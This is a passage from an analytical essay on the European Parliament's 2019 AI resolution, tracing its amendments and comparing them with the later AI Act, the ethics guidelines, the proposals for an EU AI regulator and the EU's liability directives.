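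Tamburrano wanted the resolution to repeat the Parliament's September 2018 call for an international ban on such weapons (amendment 316). The committee left this out, but the omission did not reverse the 2018 position, which the resolution cites in its opening lines. In paragraph 150 the Parliament merely notes that automated weapons "should continue to have a human-in-command approach", which implies that they all already do. Eugen Freund, an Austrian Socialist, was firmer in a written statement, insisting that moral decisions must always remain in human hands.

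The other ban would exclude companies "researching and developing artificial consciousness". The Parliament doesn't define the term or explain the ban. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who also sat on the Commission's expert group, had argued in a March 2018 STOA publication that conscious machines might suffer, possibly in huge numbers because software is easy to copy. He wanted the EU to ban research that aims to create them or risks doing so. Even a small probability of such suffering is a reason for caution.

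Paragraph 27 is a poor way to act on that concern. It covers companies but not universities, where much of the research takes place. A company could lose funding for an unrelated medical project because another team worked on consciousness. The word "researching" might also cover tests for whether a machine is conscious, which regulators would need in order to enforce a ban. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and in 2022 the EU began funding ASTOUND, a project that aims to improve the social skills of virtual agents through artificial consciousness.

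Kaili's amendment 293 proposed fitting every AI product with a "black box" to record each transaction and the logic behind it, and a "switch-off" button to deactivate it instantly at a human's request. A recorder would help investigators after an accident but would also store a great deal of personal data. Instant deactivation is dangerous in a car on a motorway. The committee rejected both devices, but more careful versions of both ideas appeared later. In 2020 the Parliament asked for a law allowing the "temporary deactivation" of unsafe systems, as Parltrack records. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to keep logs and to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state.

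### Comparison with the AI Act

Other safeguards in the resolution resemble provisions of the AI Act. This does not show that the resolution influenced the Act, since many others were asking for similar rules. The Commission's expert group, for example, recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in June 2019.

Articles 5 and 50 already apply. In 2026 the EU agreed to delay the duty in Article 27 until December 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on the same postponed rules for high-risk systems, which include systems that decide on benefits.

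| Safeguard in the resolution | AI Act | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to know, appeal and redress (153) | Article 86 | Gives a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but no right of appeal or compensation |
| Prior impact assessment (154) | Article 27 | Covers high-risk systems only, and mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
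| Disclosure of AI (175) | Article 50 | Makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious |
| Labels on deepfakes (178) | Article 50 | Has lighter rules for art and satire; toolmakers must also mark synthetic content |
| Protection from ranking (12, 69) | Article 5 | Bans scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate harm, by companies as well as authorities |
| Concern about "emotional surveillance" (13) | Article 5 | Bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
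| Penalties for "perception manipulation" (10) | Article 5 | Requires manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm |

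## Where the two positions parted: one AI law, voluntary ethics, a regulator and liability

Fox and Kaili disagreed most about how far the EU should bind companies by law. The Parliament often dealt with such disputes by asking the Commission to "analyse", "evaluate" or "consider" the matter, so later EU law is a better guide to who prevailed than the resolution.

### One law or many

The AI Act is a single law for AI in almost every field, and in 2019 the Parliament was wary of such a law. In paragraph 116 of the resolution, the Parliament wrote that a comprehensive law on AI "should be approached with caution", because the term "AI" covers everything from simple automation to general AI. The Parliament suggested that separate rules for each sector may suit industry better.

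Reinhard Bütikofer, the Greens' negotiator, proposed the paragraph, as his amendments on Parltrack show. Another of his amendments asked for ethical checks on AI research before it was funded, so he did not want weak rules. He argued that sectoral rules can be general and still detailed enough to be useful to an industry. A medical device regulator knows how surgeons work and what evidence to ask for, whereas a law for all AI has to cover both surgical robots and spam filters.

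Eugen Freund took the opposite view in a written statement in the European Parliament's record of the debate, calling urgently for European regulation of all uses of AI. Sectoral rules leave gaps because some uses are not specific to any sector. A bank, a hospital and a supermarket can all sort job applications with the same software, and none of their regulators specialises in hiring. The second STOA study, from the European Parliamentary Research Service, found arguments for both approaches. It recommended at least strong coordination, so that agencies dealing with similar algorithms could learn from one another.

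Members left open whether to have a new AI law. In paragraph 127 they want "any Union legislation on artificial intelligence" to keep up with the technology, and in paragraph 128 they want "any future EU regulatory framework on AI" to protect privacy and personal data. A member could support both without wanting a new law, and Fox himself proposed most of paragraph 127. Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Morten PETERSEN related to 2018/2088(INI)* (2018) includes an early version of paragraph 128 from the civil liberties committee. Parltrack's *29 Amendments of Angelika MLINAR related to 2018/2088(INI)* lists two further precautions contributed by Mlinar, an Austrian liberal: the Commission should regularly check whether existing laws suit AI (paragraph 114) and should have to study how new EU laws would affect AI's development (paragraph 112).

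A year later, the Commission proposed a compromise in its white paper of 19 February 2020. It favoured one law for all sectors, with most duties limited to high-risk AI. A system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Healthcare was a risky sector, for example, but a hospital's appointment software would normally not count as high-risk. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, would always count as high-risk.

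The Parliament, with many new members after the 2019 elections, soon dropped its caution. On 20 October 2020 it voted 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to formally request a law on the ethics of AI, and it attached a complete draft regulation. Parltrack lists Iban García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, as the rapporteur.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. Its high-risk rules cover AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and deciding on benefits. It places few or no requirements on most other systems. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves detailed requirements to existing laws on those products. The EU therefore chose one law but kept much of the sectoral approach that Bütikofer preferred.

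The Act also faced the problem the Parliament had raised in paragraph 127. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can write text, produce code and do many other tasks. Lawmakers had to add rules for them during the negotiations.

The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Two parliamentary committees approved their version on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the duties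 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The delay is only weak support for Bütikofer's position, because separate sectoral laws would have needed technical standards too. Overlap between laws is a better argument for it. In their report on the amendment, the European Parliament's committees asked authorities to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement" in supervising sectoral and national laws. A company that makes an AI medical device has to follow both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. Under Bütikofer's approach, it would have had to follow only one of them.

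### Voluntary ethics or binding rules

In his draft, Fox called for "an ethical charter of best practice" that companies and experts should follow. He then proposed deleting the charter and welcoming the guidelines that the Commission's expert group was already writing, according to his amendments on Parltrack. Kaili wanted to welcome the group's work but also keep the charter and extend it to companies that sell or distribute AI. The Parliament adopted both the charter (paragraph 139) and the guidelines (paragraph 144) without explaining how they would differ.

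Fox told the plenary that a code of ethics should "encourage the good actors and deter the bad ones". A code can plausibly encourage good actors by showing willing companies what to do, and its drafters can revise it much faster than lawmakers can amend a law. But a code without penalties does little to deter a company that is prepared to ignore it.

The Parliament acknowledged this possibility in paragraph 145, where it asked the Commission to analyse whether voluntary guidelines are sufficient and to suggest regulation "if necessary". The request came from an amendment, listed on Parltrack, by Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish member of the centre-right EPP. The test is oddly narrow. The Commission should check whether AI creates "economic and social divides", but the paragraph does not mention accidents, privacy or wrongful decisions.

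The expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. They set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

Much of this matches the resolution, though the guidelines are more practical. They include a list of questions for developers, such as whether a person can stop the system safely. Nobody has to answer them, and no authority checks the answers. The group also said it was not dealing with legal compliance, so the guidelines could not settle which of the seven requirements should become law.

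Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, attacked the guidelines the same day in *Der Tagesspiegel*. He had helped draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase, and he called the outcome "ethics washing", by which he meant using ethical debate to delay regulation. Even so, he considered the guidelines the best in the world.

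The Parliament had also encouraged AI companies to set up ethics boards (paragraph 148). Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics in late March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. Google had created the council voluntarily and was free to close it.

In its white paper, the Commission answered the question raised in paragraph 145. More than 350 organisations had tested the guidelines' list of questions. From their feedback, the Commission concluded that existing law already reflected some of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The AI Act made all three legal duties for high-risk systems. For other systems it encourages voluntary codes of conduct, so Fox's approach still applies where the risks are lower. Measures for environmental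 well-being also remain mostly voluntary.

### A regulator

In his draft, Fox asked the Commission to consider a task force that would give public authorities expert advice on AI, but he later moved to delete this request. Kaili wanted either a task force or a "European Oversight Mechanism", which would also guide industry, and in a separate amendment she proposed a regulatory agency (Parltrack). The Parliament dropped the task force and the mechanism but kept the agency, asking the Commission and member states to "consider" creating one that could stop a company from using its software (paragraph 187).

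This explains why paragraph 186 mentions "the proposed oversight mechanism". Kaili wrote that paragraph too, and the phrase fits the mechanism in her other amendment better than it fits the agency. The committee kept the phrase after removing the mechanism.

The process missing from paragraph 187 is in the second STOA study, whose main author was Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham. Kaili's amendment on the agency follows the study almost word for word, including the researchers' "we", which the Parliament removed. Members had heard a presentation of the study, but it was not published until April 2019, after they had voted on the passage based on it.

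The missing process is the impact assessment. A public authority would publish its definition of an algorithmic system so people could see what it planned to assess. It would then announce the purpose of a new system, study the likely errors, bias and harm, and explain how outside researchers could examine the system once it was in use. After a period for public comment, the authority would publish its final assessment, which people could challenge if it failed to address a problem. The authority would repeat the process regularly. A company would follow similar steps but could disclose the information to the regulator in confidence.

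Kaili's amendment also left out the limits that made the scheme workable. Koene and his colleagues thought that a full assessment would cost too much for most private uses, so they matched the duties to the possible harm:

- a company whose system could cause severe, irreversible harm would have to carry out an impact assessment;
- a company whose system could cause moderate, irreversible harm would accept strict liability, which means paying for harm without proof of fault, and could reduce it through certification;
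- a company with a low-risk system could accept more liability in exchange for lighter duties on transparency and assessment.

Without this scheme, the agency's task of making "the tort liability mechanism" more effective is hard to understand. Tort law decides who must pay for harm outside a contract, but the Parliament does not say which mechanism it means. Paragraph 154 requires an assessment for almost any system that could significantly affect people, but the agency would audit only the assessments of "high-level impact systems", and nobody is assigned to check the rest.

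The first task on the agency's list is a "risk assessment matrix", a table for sorting algorithms and their uses by the harm they could do to citizens. The study's matrix would also consider how many people a system affects, whether its decisions can be reversed, and how easily an outsider can verify its behaviour. If it considered only the size of the harm, it could treat a film recommendation seen by millions like a medical decision about one patient.

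The agency's greatest power would be to approve or reject uses of AI in sensitive fields before they began. Regulators approve medicines in advance because nobody can undo a fatal mistake. Software is harder to approve this way because developers keep changing it. The Parliament does not say whether an update would need new approval, how long the agency could take, or where a company could appeal. The power would also be unusual for an EU agency. The European Medicines Agency evaluates new medicines, but the Commission decides whether to approve them. However, the EU's aviation safety agency certifies aircraft designs itself, so Kaili's proposal was not impossible.

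The idea lost ground over the next few years. Karapiperis (2020) still listed it as an option, with a question mark, in *Algorithmic decision-making*, slides for an event at the Parliament in February 2020. The body would have audited impact assessments, but the slides do not mention a power to reject uses. In 2021 Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, drafted a report for the Parliament's special committee on AI. He preferred a board of existing authorities to "a costly new EU Agency for AI", according to the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021).

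The AI Act divides the agency's work among several bodies:

| Task in paragraph 187 | Who does it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Classify uses by risk | Lawmakers set the categories, and the Commission can update the list of high-risk uses |
| Investigate suspected violations | National authorities, to which anyone can complain |
| Advise other regulators | The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives |
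| Help citizens who do not know the law | No EU body |
| Approve or reject sensitive uses | Providers usually check their own systems; independent bodies check some biometric systems and many medical devices |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, comes closest to Kaili's agency. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Placing the office inside the Commission avoided the expense of a new agency but made the office less independent, because the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the countries where most large AI companies are based.

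Kaili was more concerned with decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan or benefit, and the Act leaves oversight of most of those to national authorities. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. A European agency would have avoided that problem, but it would have needed its own staff and budget.

### Who pays for the harm

Under a 1985 EU directive, producers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is difficult when the evidence is in a company's data. In 2019 it was also unclear whether software counted as a product.

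In his draft, Fox asked regulators to distinguish deliberate wrongdoing from mistakes due to "innovative practices", a phrase he later changed to "unintentional mistakes". The distinction makes sense for punishment, since fear of severe penalties could stop a company from trying something useful. It makes less sense for compensation, because a patient's loss is the same whether or not the mistake was honest. The liability passage in the adopted text (paragraphs 131 to 133) does not make the distinction.

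The Parliament instead adopted Kaili's demand that AI engineers "or the companies employing them" remain accountable for harm to "present and future generations" (paragraph 133). This is too vague to serve as a liability rule. It could make an employee personally responsible for an employer's product, and people not yet born cannot sue. Fox's draft had made the operator of an algorithm accountable, and Fox wanted to add the provider, but the adopted text mentions neither (paragraph 165).

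In February 2020, more than six months late, the Commission published the liability report that Vella had promised, along with the white paper. That October the Parliament formally requested a law under which operators of high-risk AI would have to pay for harm even without proof of fault, and carry insurance. It proposed limiting compensation for death or injury to €2 million. Voss was the rapporteur, and the resolution passed by 626 votes to 25.

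The Commission responded in September 2022 by proposing a revision of the 1985 directive and an AI Liability Directive, which covered claims that depend on fault. If a company used hiring software that unlawfully rejected women, for example, a rejected applicant might be unable to show how the company's carelessness had affected her result. Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, a court could order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had caused the result. The company could try to disprove this. The proposal was milder than the Parliament's request, because the applicant would still have needed to show fault.

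The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Some members of the Parliament objected, but on 20 May the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 for a draft opinion that rejected the proposal and called it premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since neither the AI Act's high-risk rules nor the revised product liability law applied yet. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

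The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a fault that appears after the sale, for example because of an update it supplied.

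These changes help someone injured by a faulty robot, but not the rejected job applicant or the woman wrongly refused housing benefit by a city. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so both women would have to rely on other laws, mostly national ones. The EU has updated the liability rules that the Parliament complained about in paragraph 132, but not for the kind of harm that most concerned Kaili.

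### Evidence of influence

There is little evidence that the resolution caused any of these laws. The Commission's written response, which Parltrack lists as SP(2019)327, was a routine step. Vella's speech is more informative. He praised the passages on funding, skills and ethics, where the Commission already had plans, and did not mention the proposed agency.

Ursula von der Leyen's campaign to lead the Commission probably mattered more. In July 2019, when she needed the Parliament's votes, she promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. Her Commission published the white paper in that time and proposed the AI Act a year later. The Commission's explanatory memorandum to the Act begins its account of the Parliament's work on AI with the resolutions of October 2020.

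Members continued to cite the 2019 text. Voss's draft report (European Parliament, 2021) lists it alongside the resolutions on robotics and autonomous weapons, but such lists are customary and do not show that he relied on it. The agency's risk matrix resembles the AI Act's risk categories, though the Commission had other models. Its white paper mentions a five-level risk scheme from the October 2019 report of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body.
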